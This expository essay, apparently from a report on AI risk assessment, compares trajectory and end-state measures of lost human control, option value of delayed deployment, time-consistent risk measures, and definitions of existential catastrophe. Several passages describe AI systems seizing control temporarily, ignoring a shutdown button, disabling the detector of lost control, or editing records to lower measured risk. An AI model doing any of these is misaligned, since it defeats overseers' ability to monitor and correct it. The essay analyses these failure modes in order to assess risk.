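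If the memory can hold any real number, a single number can record an entire trajectory. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proved that a discounted sum can do this if the rewards and discount factor are chosen so that no two trajectories have the same sum. For example, suppose each period without control scores 1 and the discount factor is 0.1. A lapse in periods 2 and 3 then gives 0.11, and a lapse from period 2 to period 9 gives 0.11111111. Each digit shows whether control was absent in a particular period, so a function of this number can reproduce any loss that depends on when control was absent.

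Every trajectory loss is therefore an end-state loss on some enlarged state, as the sceptic claims. Rewriting the loss this way does not change how any policy is judged. Policy A is still far more likely than policy B to end with the flag raised, and an assessor still has to decide whether a raised flag is a loss.

### What the world itself records

With this construction, the disagreement is about what the state should include instead of how to define the loss. A physical end state preserves some traces of what happened, such as deaths, survivors' memories and data that an AI system copied to an outside server. It preserves little of other events, such as a month of fear that nobody wrote down or a machine's decisions that people later reversed.

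Two histories can end with the same people, in the same health, with the same memories and documents. In one, a thousand people spent a month in severe pain during a lapse of control. Their injuries then healed completely, and a drug removed every memory of the month. The assessor's running total differs between the histories, but nothing in the world at the horizon corresponds to the difference. Anyone who thinks the month of pain made things worse needs a loss that depends on more than the physical end state, whatever notation they use. Someone who accepts only end-state losses has to say that the pain stopped counting once its last trace was gone.

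If the laws of nature are deterministic and reversible, two different histories can never reach exactly the same microscopic state, because running the laws backwards would recover the past. In principle, a loss that is a function of every particle's final position and motion could therefore account for the pain in this example. But nobody could write down or evaluate such a function, and it would use the end state only to reconstruct what came before. Assessors work with coarse descriptions such as "people are in control", and many histories end in the same state under such a description.

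Unlike an assessor's total, a record inside the world can also be altered. If the loss depends on what a logbook contains at the horizon, operators or AI systems that can edit the logbook can reduce the loss without preventing any lapse. If nobody can edit it, the loss depends on the actual events, and calling it a trajectory loss is clearer.

Long periods can hide short lapses just as infrequent checks do, since a year labelled "control" can include a week without it. The choice of states therefore determines which events any loss defined on them can count.

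### Sets of acceptable policies

A regulator might list the acceptable policies instead of defining a loss. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, could express such a list. The list can be any non-empty set of policies that each prescribe one action in every state. The reward expresses the list if all the policies on it have the same expected total reward, discounted over time, and every other policy has less.

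Some sets can't meet this standard. In their main counterexample, there are two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. For a more concrete version, suppose that a company must hold exactly one shutdown drill a year, in either the first or the second half. Let a drill score p points in the first half and q points in the second, while skipping a drill scores nothing:

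| Policy | Total score | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Drill in the first half only | p | Yes |
| Drill in the second half only | q | Yes |
| Drill in both halves | p + q | No |
| No drill | 0 | No |

Drilling only in the first half beats drilling in both halves only if q is negative, while drilling only in the second half beats not drilling at all only if q is positive. No scores satisfy both conditions, because the value of drilling in the second half depends on whether drilling took place in the first.

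Adding a one-bit flag to the state to record whether the company drilled in the first half solves the problem. In the second half, the company scores one point for drilling if it has not already drilled, or for not drilling if it has. Both acceptable policies then score 1 and the others score 0. However, the flag also lets the company react to what it did in the first half, so there are eight policies to classify instead of four. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that rewards could depend on history, but they ask only what is possible with a fixed set of states.

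They also consider a looser standard that can tolerate some lapses. Acceptable policies may have different total losses, as long as each total is lower than that of every unacceptable policy. Suppose a policy is acceptable if control lapses in at most one of two periods. Under the strict standard, a lapse in either period must add no loss, because a policy with one lapse must have the same total as a policy with none. Two lapses then add no loss either. Under the looser standard, a loss of 1 per lapse works, since acceptable policies total 0 or 1 and the unacceptable one totals 2.

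Such failures are common even in small problems. Abel and colleagues tested many settings, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express all 200 sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. An efficient algorithm can tell whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, construct it, which makes any small model easy to check. The result shows that scoring each step in isolation can fail even when everyone agrees on which policies are acceptable, but it is not an argument against trajectory losses.

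### When no record is necessary

The reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning holds that all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the conditions under which this is true. Four of them are the standard axioms of expected utility. Preferences must cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, stay the same when both options are mixed with the same third option, and have no infinite jumps in value. These axioms guarantee a number for every history, and one could assign each step the change in that number. But calculating the change may require remembering the entire history.

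A fifth axiom removes the need for memory. In terms of losses, it requires that

L(e, h) = c(e) + γ(e) × L(h)

Here e is the first event, h is everything after it, c(e) is the cost of the event, and γ(e) is a weight between 0 and 1 on what follows. The weight works like a discount factor, except that it can depend on what happened. Three of the measures already have this form. In each of them, a period with control costs 0 and has a weight of 1, while a period without control has these values:

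| Measure | Cost of a period without control | Weight on what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 | 1 |
| Ever-lost | 1 | 0 |
| Random-grace | 1 − exp(−q) | exp(−q) |

The ever-lost measure gives no weight to anything after the first loss of control. An assessor who therefore treats the history as ending there doesn't need a flag to record that control was lost.

A fixed grace period breaks the axiom. With an allowance of one period, the sequences "lapse, control" and "control, control" both have a loss of 0. If another lapse is added before each, the first contains two consecutive periods without control, so its loss is 1, while the second still has a loss of 0. No weight can turn two equal losses into unequal ones, so this measure needs a counter. The drill rule breaks the axiom for a similar reason, since what happened in the first half reverses which action is better in the second.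 Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel and others resolved the original counterexample by constructing new states.

A limit on risk cannot be rewritten as an expected loss to minimize, even if the loss depends on a complete record of the trajectory. Suppose that three policies have a 0.1%, a 1% and a 3% chance of the same lapse, and otherwise lead to the same uninterrupted control. A regulator with a 2% limit considers the first two equally acceptable and rejects the third. If the first two have the same expected loss, the lapse must add nothing to the loss, so the third must have the same expected loss too. Subramani and colleagues proved a general version of this result about thresholds. The limit has to be applied as a separate step, after averaging over trajectories.

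Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits on expected totals can also violate the axiom about mixing. The earlier random choice between policies A and B illustrates why, since mixing an unacceptable policy with a safer one brought the expected total within the limit. This could be a reason to distrust either limits or the axiom. For decisions about public safety, wanting a limit seems legitimate, and the violation looks more like a warning about random choices than a refutation of limits.

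Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying goals and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimize. A long-run average, for example, is unaffected by a lapse that people permanently repair. Their comparison covers only policies that choose actions based only on the current state, and some of the results would change for policies with memory.

### Control as a goal for an AI system

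Alignment researchers have had a closely related argument about the goals of AI systems. It concerns corrigibility, which here means that a system lets people switch it off or change its goals, without resisting and without trying to get them to press the switch. Some researchers argue that a goal defined purely over future states is the wrong kind of goal for a corrigible system. A system could achieve the goal "people will end up in control" by seizing control now and handing it back later, but that plan would violate the goal "people will remain in control", which applies to the whole course of events. On this view, a system should judge plans both by their results and by whether people stay in control throughout.

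One objection is that preferences over trajectories are too broad a category to explain much. In a stock example, a restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and ends up with the pizza they started with. This looks irrational if the customer cares about which pizza they eat, but sensible if they enjoy making the waiter run. Any behaviour is ideal under some ranking of trajectories, so we can't infer anything about a system's safety from the fact that it has preferences over trajectories unless we know what those preferences are.

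Critics add that preferences over trajectories may produce even more power-seeking than preferences over states, because most possible rankings of whole histories give weight to the distant future, and power helps a system shape it. Defenders reply that a preference not to turn left now is also a preference over trajectories, and it gives a system little reason to seek power. The reply is sound, since a designer would not pick a ranking at random, but the objection does show that moving from states to trajectories does not by itself make a system safe. Some formal proposals for a shutdown button already scored whole histories without solving the problem.

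Whether a system can be switched off depends on what would happen if someone tried. Two systems could run for a year without anyone pressing the off button, and everything people could observe could be the same, even though one would have obeyed the button and the other would have ignored it. Neither an end-state loss nor a loss over the observed trajectory can distinguish these systems. Abel and colleagues give a formal counterpart in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues exclude a preference between two such policies from their definition of a goal, because both policies lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

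An assessor of control can't easily exclude hypothetical questions about what a system would do. One remedy is to include the hypothetical in the definition of the state, so that "control is absent" means "people could not stop the system if they tried". Another is to press the stop button at random times. Two systems that differ only in whether they would obey the button then behave differently with some probability, and an ordinary trajectory loss can distinguish them. Random tests also provide evidence about whether people have control, which the definition alone does not.

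The phrase "preferences over trajectories" confused many participants in the debate, and its original proponents now speak of preferences that are not exclusively about future states. The new wording makes a more useful distinction. If a system has preferences only about the years 3000 and 4000, and its plan will be finished long before then, its preferences are still exclusively about future states. The other kind of preference can give weight to what happens while the plan is under way.

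The loss that an assessor uses and the goals that an AI system has are separate choices. Abel and colleagues make a similar separation between Alice, who decides what she wants done, and Bob, a learning agent who responds to the reward she sets. Alice may know much more about the situation than Bob can perceive. Similarly, an assessor can keep a running total of lapses that the AI system never sees, and keeping it gives the system no motive to seek power. The power-seeking objection therefore applies to the goals developers should build into a system, not to trajectory-level risk assessment. The two choices become linked if developers train a system on the assessor's loss. A system that learns to keep the ever-lost flag at zero might do so by leaving people in control, or by disabling whatever detects that they have lost control.

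## Irreversible choices and risk that is assessed again midway

Someone who counts only the end state still has a reason to prefer reversible choices, because information often arrives after a decision and only a person who can still change course can use it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied this idea to building on wild land, and the economist Claude Henry published the same result that year. Economists call it the irreversibility effect. When information is on its way, an irreversible choice has an extra disadvantage because it removes the option of acting on that information.

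### The value of waiting for an answer

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A decision-maker can develop a tract of land now, later or never. Development is all or nothing, and nobody can undo it. The benefits in the second period depend on an unknown fact θ, which becomes clear at the start of that period. Let B_1 and B_2 be the benefits in the two periods, with 1 standing for developed land and 0 for wild land. The two choices are then worth

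develop now: B_1(1) + E[B_2(1, θ)]

wait: B_1(0) + E[max{B_2(0, θ), B_2(1, θ)}]

The maximum is inside the expectation because someone who waits chooses after learning θ. An analyst who ignores the coming information takes the two expectations first and then picks the larger. The option value of waiting is the difference between these calculations:

E[max{B_2(0, θ), B_2(1, θ)}] − max{E[B_2(0, θ)], E[B_2(1, θ)]}

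It is never negative, because choosing after learning the answer cannot do worse on average than choosing without it. This holds even without risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have left the information out.

Suppose a developer can deploy an AI system that will turn out to be worth +10 or −8, with equal odds. Deploying irreversibly now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. Waiting lowers the payoff by 1 but reveals the system's value, so the developer would deploy only in the good case, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. The option value is also 4, because the second period is worth 5 on average if the developer knows the system's value and 1 otherwise. A developer who compared deploying now only with never deploying would deploy and give up 3.

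A positive option value does not always justify delay. Under the full decision rule in *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), a developer should wait if the option value, plus the value of being able to deploy later even without new information, exceeds the gain from deploying now rather than never. Suppose the cost of 1 is what users lose by going without the system for a period. Never deploying is then worth −1 and deploying now is worth 1, a gain of 2. The option value is 4, and being able to deploy later without new information adds 1. The total of 5 exceeds 2, so the developer should wait. If waiting cost 4.5 instead of 1, the option value would still be 4, but waiting would be worth only 0.5, which is less than the 1 from deploying now, so the developer should deploy at once.

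Traeger also distinguishes this option value from the one Dixit and Pindyck popularized in investment theory. Theirs measures the net gain from being able to postpone a decision, which is 3 in the example. The two concepts measure different things, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent, and adding the wrong one to a cost-benefit calculation can reverse its conclusion.

### When the effect is absent or reversed

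The effect requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, as the OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The information must also be able to change the decision. If the system could turn out to be worth either +10 or +2, the developer would deploy it in both cases, so the option value would be zero.

Imperfect information is worth less than perfect information, but it can still justify waiting. Suppose a safety test gives the right answer 75% of the time, whichever case is true. After a good result, deployment is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 5.5 on average. After a bad result it is worth −3.5, so the developer does not deploy. Waiting for the test is then worth 0.5 × 5.5 − 1 = 1.75, which is still more than deploying now is worth. Waiting breaks even with deploying now if the test is right two thirds of the time. Below about 56%, the test would be worthless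 because the developer would deploy whatever the result.

In the original model, information arrives over time, whether or not anyone develops the land. This may be the weakest assumption for AI, since some faults could appear only in use. If only deployment can reveal the answer, waiting one period is worth −1 + 1 = 0, which is worse than deploying at once.

Delay can also cause permanent losses. The OECD notes that both the benefits of a project and the money spent on it may be irreversible, and gives fishing fleets as an example of equipment with no other use. If a medical AI system would save lives, the deaths during a delay are permanent, so the irreversibility effect does not by itself favour delay.

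Few real decisions are all or nothing. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher write in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the original papers established the effect for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that grow in proportion to the amount invested. When a developer can choose how many users to serve, the prospect of better information can be a reason to commit more now, because that information will make it easier to adapt later. Gollier, Jullien and Treich found in 2000 that this can happen when people's relative risk aversion is constant and greater than one. Epstein argued in 1980 that the effect also fails when today's choice directly changes tomorrow's benefits as well as limiting tomorrow's options. In one of his models, a firm buys capital before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. The prospect of learning the price can raise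 or lower its demand for capital, depending on how easily workers can replace machines.

Narain and colleagues reply that these conditions are sufficient for the effect but not necessary. They also define the effect as a move towards the choice that leaves the most flexibility, which is not always the smallest investment, and find that under this definition it holds in Epstein's model of the firm. They accept two exceptions, which they consider special and probably unimportant in practice. The result for all-or-nothing choices therefore still holds, but a claim that uncertainty always favours a smaller deployment needs an argument about the particular benefits and risks.

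### A trial that people can reverse

The developer might also run a trial and withdraw the system if the trial goes wrong. Suppose the trial reveals the bad case after a loss of 2. The expected value of the trial is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, the same as waiting. Suppose also that the bad case is a loss of control, which is permanent after an irreversible deployment but ends in a trial when the developer withdraws the system.

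| Choice | Expected worth | Control absent at the horizon | Control ever lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy irreversibly now | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Wait for the answer | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Run a reversible trial | 4 | 0% | 50% |

With any limit below 50%, both waiting and the trial are acceptable under the end-state measure. The ever-lost measure rules out the trial because the trial goes wrong half the time, which gives it the same risk as the irreversible deployment. If only deployment can reveal the answer, the ever-lost measure leaves the developer no acceptable way to find out, and the only remaining choice is never to deploy, which is worth −1.

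This is a serious drawback of the ever-lost measure, but the trial's good score under the end-state measure depends on withdrawal working. If w is the chance that withdrawal fails in the bad case and the full loss of 8 follows, the trial is worth 4 − 3w and has an end-state risk of w/2. A 2% limit on that risk requires w to be at most 4%, and the trial is still worth 3.88 when w is 4%. Because the expected worth barely changes as withdrawal becomes less reliable, the developer has little reason to notice the problem without a separate limit.

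The type of loss also affects how much the trial is worth. If the loss of 2 is entirely harm that leaves no trace, such as the forgotten pain in the earlier example, it is not included in an end-state loss. The trial is then worth 5 and is better than waiting.

### Risk measures for final values and for whole processes

*Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures for Bounded Discrete-Time Processes* (Cheridito, Delbaen and Kupper, 2004) defines risk for a whole value process X_0, X_1, ..., X_T, such as an insurer's surplus at each date. The risk ρ(X) is the smallest amount of cash that would make the process acceptable. A process that is at least as high as another at every date, whatever happens, must not have a higher risk, and adding an amount m in cash from the start must lower the risk by exactly m.

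The **acceptance set** contains every process that needs no extra cash:

{X : ρ(X) ≤ 0}

A risk measure on final values is the special case in which ρ depends only on X_T. Suppose that an insurer's surplus is certain to be 5, then −3, then 6. This process is acceptable with 6 to spare if the measure depends only on the final value, but the insurer needs another 3 in cash if the measure depends on the lowest point. The timing of the cash also matters, because an extra 3 at the last date would not cover the earlier deficit. *Risk measures for processes and BSDEs* (Penner and Réveillac, 2018) emphasizes this sensitivity to timing as the main difference from measures on final values.

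The difference is partly notational, as it was for losses. The survey *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2009) reports that one can treat a risk measure for processes as a measure for single random quantities on a larger space, where each point combines a scenario with a date.

### Time consistency

A regulator who approves a plan will usually review it later. Cheridito and colleagues call a family of risk measures **time consistent** if the risk is the same whether one calculates it directly or in two steps backwards. Let φ = −ρ be the risk-adjusted value. With three dates, time consistency requires

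φ_0(X_0, X_1, X_2) = φ_0(X_0, φ_1, φ_1)

where φ_1 is the risk-adjusted value as calculated at date 1, with the information available then. In terms of acceptance sets, a process is acceptable over the whole period exactly when it is the sum of a process that is acceptable up to the review and one that is acceptable from the review on.

An end-state loss does not guarantee that a risk assessed directly will match the same risk assessed again midway. Suppose that a regulator worries about permanent loss of control over two years and takes the worst case over two models. In one model, the chance of permanent loss is 10% in the first year and 1% in the second. In the other, the order is reversed. Each model gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 10.9%, so this is also the worst case over the full two years. If the regulator instead takes the worst case for each year separately, it is 10% both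 times, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. With a limit of 15%, the regulator would accept the policy under the first calculation and reject it under the second. The results differ because neither model has a 10% risk in both years. Cheridito and colleagues prove that worst-case measures on final values are time consistent if the set of models also contains every model made by joining the earlier part of one to the later part of another.

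A trajectory loss can fail even with a single model and a plain average. Cheridito and colleagues give an example with four equally likely histories, each valued at its lowest point. At date 1, an assessor can tell only whether the history is among the first two or the last two.

| History | Date 0 | Date 1 | Date 2 | Lowest point | Lowest point from date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
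| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The direct average of the lowest points is 0.75. Calculating in two steps gives values at date 1 of 2.5 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Since the process started at 2, the lowest points become 2 and 0, and their average is 1. The calculation at date 1 overvalues the first history because it leaves out that the value has already been as low as 2.

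Here the problem arises because the assessor starts afresh at the review. An assessor who carries the lowest point so far into date 1 gets 1.5 and 0, which average 0.75 as before. The same mistake can occur with a grace period. If the allowance is three periods and a review falls in the middle of a four-period lapse, an assessor who resets the counter sees two lapses of two periods and accepts both. The ever-lost probability avoids this problem because nothing after the first loss of control can change it. Averages over time also avoid it, provided that the set of models contains every splice.

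### A plan that passes at the start and fails midway

**Conditional value-at-risk** (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary mean when α = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α approaches zero.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) shows that the best choice under CVaR can reverse when risk is assessed again midway. Its abstract example can be read as a deployment. With probability 0.9 all goes well, and the result is worth 2. With probability 0.1 a problem appears, and the developer can either shut the system down, which is worth 0, or attempt a repair. The repair leads to 1 with probability 0.9 and to −2 with probability 0.1.

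At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of exactly the cases in which the problem appears. A plan to shut down gives 0 in all of them, so its CVaR is 0. A plan to repair gives −2 with probability 0.01 and 1 with probability 0.09, so its CVaR is

(0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7

The plan to repair is therefore better. But once the problem has appeared, the worst tenth of the repair's outcomes gives −2, while shutting down still gives 0. Someone who reapplies the same standard at this point rejects the repair that was part of the approved plan.

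Gagne and Dayan compare three versions of CVaR for decisions made in stages. The fixed version uses the same α at every stage and produces this reversal. The precommitted version adjusts α along the way to stay consistent with the initial assessment. When the problem appears, the remaining outcomes are the original worst tenth, so α rises from 0.1 to 1 and the repair still scores 0.7. The nested version applies CVaR to the later CVaR values instead of to the final outcomes.

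| Version | Repair, seen from the start | Repair, once the problem appears | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.7 | −2 | Plans to repair, then shuts down |
| Precommitted | 0.7 | 0.7 | Repairs |
| Nested | −2 | −2 | Shuts down |

The precommitted and nested versions are both time consistent, but each has an awkward feature. In a simulated grid, Gagne and Dayan had agents either move towards a reward of 3 on the right or give up on the left for a loss of 2, with a loss of 15 for slipping off the bottom. At α = 0.18, the nested agent gave up at the start, and the fixed agent set out for the reward but turned back after slipping. The precommitted agent kept heading for the reward even from the bottom row, where an agent starting there with the same α would have given up. If a developer wanted to take large risks in a crisis because its plan had looked good beforehand, a regulator might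 reasonably refuse.

The nested version can give far too much weight to remote dangers. Gagne and Dayan add to their example a chain of unlikely steps that ends in a result of −5. The chance of reaching that result is one in 10,000 from the start, but the nested version scores each stage by its worst tenth, which is always the −5 carried back from later stages. It therefore ranks a certain result of −4 above the chain.

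The nested version is not always stricter, though. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), a reward of 1 comes only after a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of a failure that ends the process. With α = 0.1, the nested version treats each 5% chance as 50%, so three steps reduce the reward's value to 0.125. Ordinary CVaR from the start gives 0, because the chance of failure over three steps is 14%, so the worst tenth of outcomes are all failures. The effect of nesting depends on the structure of the problem, so a regulator can't assume that more frequent reviews make the measure more cautious.

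There is little evidence about which version of CVaR people follow. Gagne and Dayan fitted all three to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage task. Allowing for risk aversion improved the fit for about 40% of the participants, but the three versions fitted equally well because the task was too simple to distinguish between them.

Time inconsistency comes from the risk measure and from how an assessor applies it at each review, so it can arise with either a trajectory loss or an end-state loss. In the repair example, the reversal would be the same whether the numbers described the world at the horizon or the total harm along the way.

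Even under a time-consistent measure, an approved plan can later exceed its risk limit. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of reaching a situation where the chance of permanent loss is 15%, and is otherwise safe. The total risk is 1.5%, whether calculated in one step or two, which meets a limit of 2%. But if the dangerous situation occurs, the risk from then on is 15%, which exceeds the limit. Acciaio and Penner describe a weaker requirement that works in the opposite direction, where a position that is acceptable in every scenario tomorrow must already be acceptable today. A regulator who wants approval to last has to impose the limit in every situation the policy might reach, which is much stricter than imposing it once.

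### Building the risk measure around the policy

Another approach is to choose the later risk measures so that they agree with the original plan. Ideally, they would combine to give the original measure and would depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes (law invariance). Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, recall that among the standard (coherent) risk measures, only the average and the worst case allow this, so CVaR does not. They instead start from a given policy and construct later measures that make it time consistent.

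The construction compares the policy with each alternative, using only outcomes in which the policy's immediate cost is no higher than the alternative's. It subtracts the policy's cost and takes the largest remaining risk over all alternatives. The policy then scores zero at every stage, and no alternative can score lower. The method works whenever no alternative has a lower immediate cost in every outcome.

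Even a reckless policy can easily meet that condition. In the deployment example, suppose that waiting causes a loss of 1 in the first period, while irreversible deployment causes no loss until the second. Deploying at once then satisfies the condition. In the bad case, the developer has no choices left, so the construction subtracts the whole loss of 8 and counts it as zero. Deploying at once gets a risk of 0 and waiting gets a risk of 1, although waiting is worth 3 more on average and avoids a 50% chance of permanent loss. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the chosen policy and are not law invariant. A regulator would therefore have to fix the risk measure before seeing the policy, since a developer who could choose both could make almost any plan look consistent.

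## Philosophical definitions of catastrophe and the role of permanence

Philosophers who write about the worst outcomes for humanity usually define them as permanent, which excludes any disaster from which humanity recovers. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His examples of global risks that humanity could endure include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years. Either would make life far worse than it could be, but neither is an existential risk under his definition because the harm would not be permanent.

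Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, changed the wording to premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". "Premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs out of usable energy. Bostrom counts such an ending as a success if humanity has realized a reasonably large part of its potential by then. The paper also counts recurrent collapse as an existential catastrophe, although each collapse on its own is a lapse. In this scenario, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers until humanity dies out without ever reaching the highest level of technology.

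In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and explained losing that potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This wording drops the term "permanent", but "locked" still conveys permanence.

"Potential" shifts attention from present conditions to the futures that are still open. In a passage quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis, Ord compares humanity to a child whose parents choose not to educate it. Nobody suffers at first, but the choice may lock in a terrible outcome. So an existential catastrophe could happen on an ordinary day, such as if the world permanently gave up further technological progress, but a decade of terror would not count if all the good futures were still open afterwards.

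### From potential to expected value

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks what "potential" could mean. If it means the value of the best future still possible, it would almost never fall, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that people overthrow it. The best future remains possible, so under this definition no potential has been lost.

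Potential might instead mean the expected value if humanity acts as well as it can. This excludes the cases that worry people, since a permanent dictatorship is a danger precisely because humanity may not act well. Greaves concludes that the only useful reading is plain expected value. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had reached the same view using a similar example of a dictatorship. Denying that the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, because people have the same reasons to avoid it. But if it is one by Bostrom's definition and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was not permanent.

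Greaves distinguishes two ways of judging an event. Judged after the fact (*ex post*), an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. If helping a stranger across the road changes who is born later, and this leads to a permanent dictatorship a century on, then helping the stranger counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but perhaps harmless, because nobody could have predicted the outcome and refusing to help might just as easily have had the same effect.

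Judged before the fact (*ex ante*), an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is the value of a possible history of the world, and p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports. p_C is p after supposing that C happens, and p_X is p after supposing that humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. The fraction α is large; Greaves suggests 90% but also considers 50% reasonable. Suppose the future is worth 100 more than immediate extinction, and life under the dictatorship is worth no more than extinction. If there is a 1% chance of escape, the takeover lowers expected value, measured relative to extinction, from 100 to 1. This 99% loss exceeds both thresholds.

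If people do escape, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this history an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", a very large gain in expected value. The same history, judged after the fact, contains only a bad period that ended.

The two methods can also disagree about a policy, because a threshold on expected value treats a probable permanent loss as certain and ignores a less probable one. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of leading to a takeover, which has a 40% chance of being permanent and otherwise ends soon with little harm. The risk of existential catastrophe is 4% when judged after the fact. When judged before the fact with α at 50%, the takeover itself is not an existential catastrophe, because it destroys only about 40% of expected value, although a later event that closed off escape could be one. If the chance of permanence were 60%, the takeover would count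 in full and the risk would be 10%, compared with 6% when judged after the fact.

### A takeover that nobody knows is permanent

Greaves uses the Secret Lock-in case to examine when a catastrophe happens. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. People organize a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Everyone else's hope is rational given what they know, and they may go on hoping for the rest of human history or discover the truth at some point.

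Intuitively, the catastrophe is the takeover, and the discovery only brings news of it. Not every definition agrees:

| How the definition measures the loss | Permanent takeover counts | Discovery counts |
|---|---|---|
| Value actually lost | Yes | No |
| Fall over time in the value people have reason to expect | No | Yes |
| Expected value after learning of the event (conditioning) | Yes | Yes |
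| Expected value if the event were to happen (imaging) | Yes | No |
| Fall over time in expected value by objective chances | Yes | No |

The second definition fails because it counts an event as a catastrophe only if people's evidence comes to support despair. It therefore excludes catastrophes that people never discover. It also excludes sudden extinction, which leaves nobody to revise their expectations.

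Conditioning and imaging are two ways to work out new probabilities given an event. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent, so they expect the future to be worth 80 out of 100. Conditioning is based on what they should believe on learning that they will discover proof of permanence. They should believe that the regime is permanent, so expected value falls to 0 and the discovery counts as a catastrophe. Imaging is based on what the discovery would cause. Finding evidence does not make a regime permanent, so the chance of permanence stays at 20% and expected value stays at 80. Under imaging, the evidence is therefore misleading in most of the possible worlds where people find it.

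The takeover counts under imaging only if the description of the event includes the lock-in. With the same figures, supposing that "a dictatorship takes over" lowers expected value from 100 to 80, which is too little to count, while supposing that "a permanent dictatorship takes over" lowers it to 0. An assessor also has to use the probabilities from before the takeover, because once everyone knows that a permanent dictatorship exists, supposing that it exists no longer lowers expected value.

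Objective chances avoid the second problem, because the chance of recovery falls when the regime acquires the technology, whether or not anyone knows about it. But they have to come from some theory of how societies behave, and it is unclear which theory should determine these chances. Greaves prefers imaging but does not claim that the question is settled.

She also doubts that dating the catastrophe to the discovery would lead people to waste effort on preventing the discovery, because they could hardly make bad news less likely without making good news less likely too. This argument holds for expected value, but not for a limit on the probability of catastrophe. If a regulator counted only discoveries, an operator could reduce the measured risk to zero by destroying all evidence about permanence.

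### A century in a million years

All of these definitions assign value to the whole history, for the same reason that Bostrom wrote "premature". If the horizon is the end of the universe, humanity is extinct in every history, so a loss that depends only on the last state would be the same for all of them. A flourishing future and an early death differ only in what happens before that state. In the terms used for AI policies, these definitions describe trajectory-level losses.

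Permanence still matters so much because most of the value lies in the future. Bostrom's "integral of losses" adds up loss over all of time. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, each worth the same, and spends 100 of them in a dystopia worth nothing. The dystopia destroys 0.01% of the total value. With α at 50%, it would count as an existential catastrophe only if it lasted half a million years, or if each of its 100 years destroyed as much value as 5,000 good years provide.

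A dystopia's indirect effect can easily be larger than its direct one. If it also raises the chance of early extinction by one percentage point, expected value falls by a further 1%, about 100 times the direct loss. On these assumptions, a temporary loss of control matters mainly because it might lead to a permanent one. Although the loss is measured over the whole trajectory, it ranks policies almost as an end-state measure would, as the duration measure did over long horizons.

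The result depends on the length of the future. Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction per year. If that rate never changed, humanity could expect about 1,000 more years. A 100-year dystopia starting now would then take up about 9.5% of the expected future, and one lasting about 690 years would take up half.

Bostrom's maxipok principle, which he offers only as a rule of thumb, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If permanent loss of control is such a catastrophe and a temporary lapse is not, the principle ranks policies the same way the end-state measure does.

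He also recommends pursuing a "sustainable trajectory" rather than a sustainable state. This advice is about where a path leads, so someone who cares only about the end state could accept it, even though it can sound like support for trajectory-level loss. His example is a rocket in mid-air, which could hover for longer by burning less fuel but would then crash. It does better to burn more and reach space.

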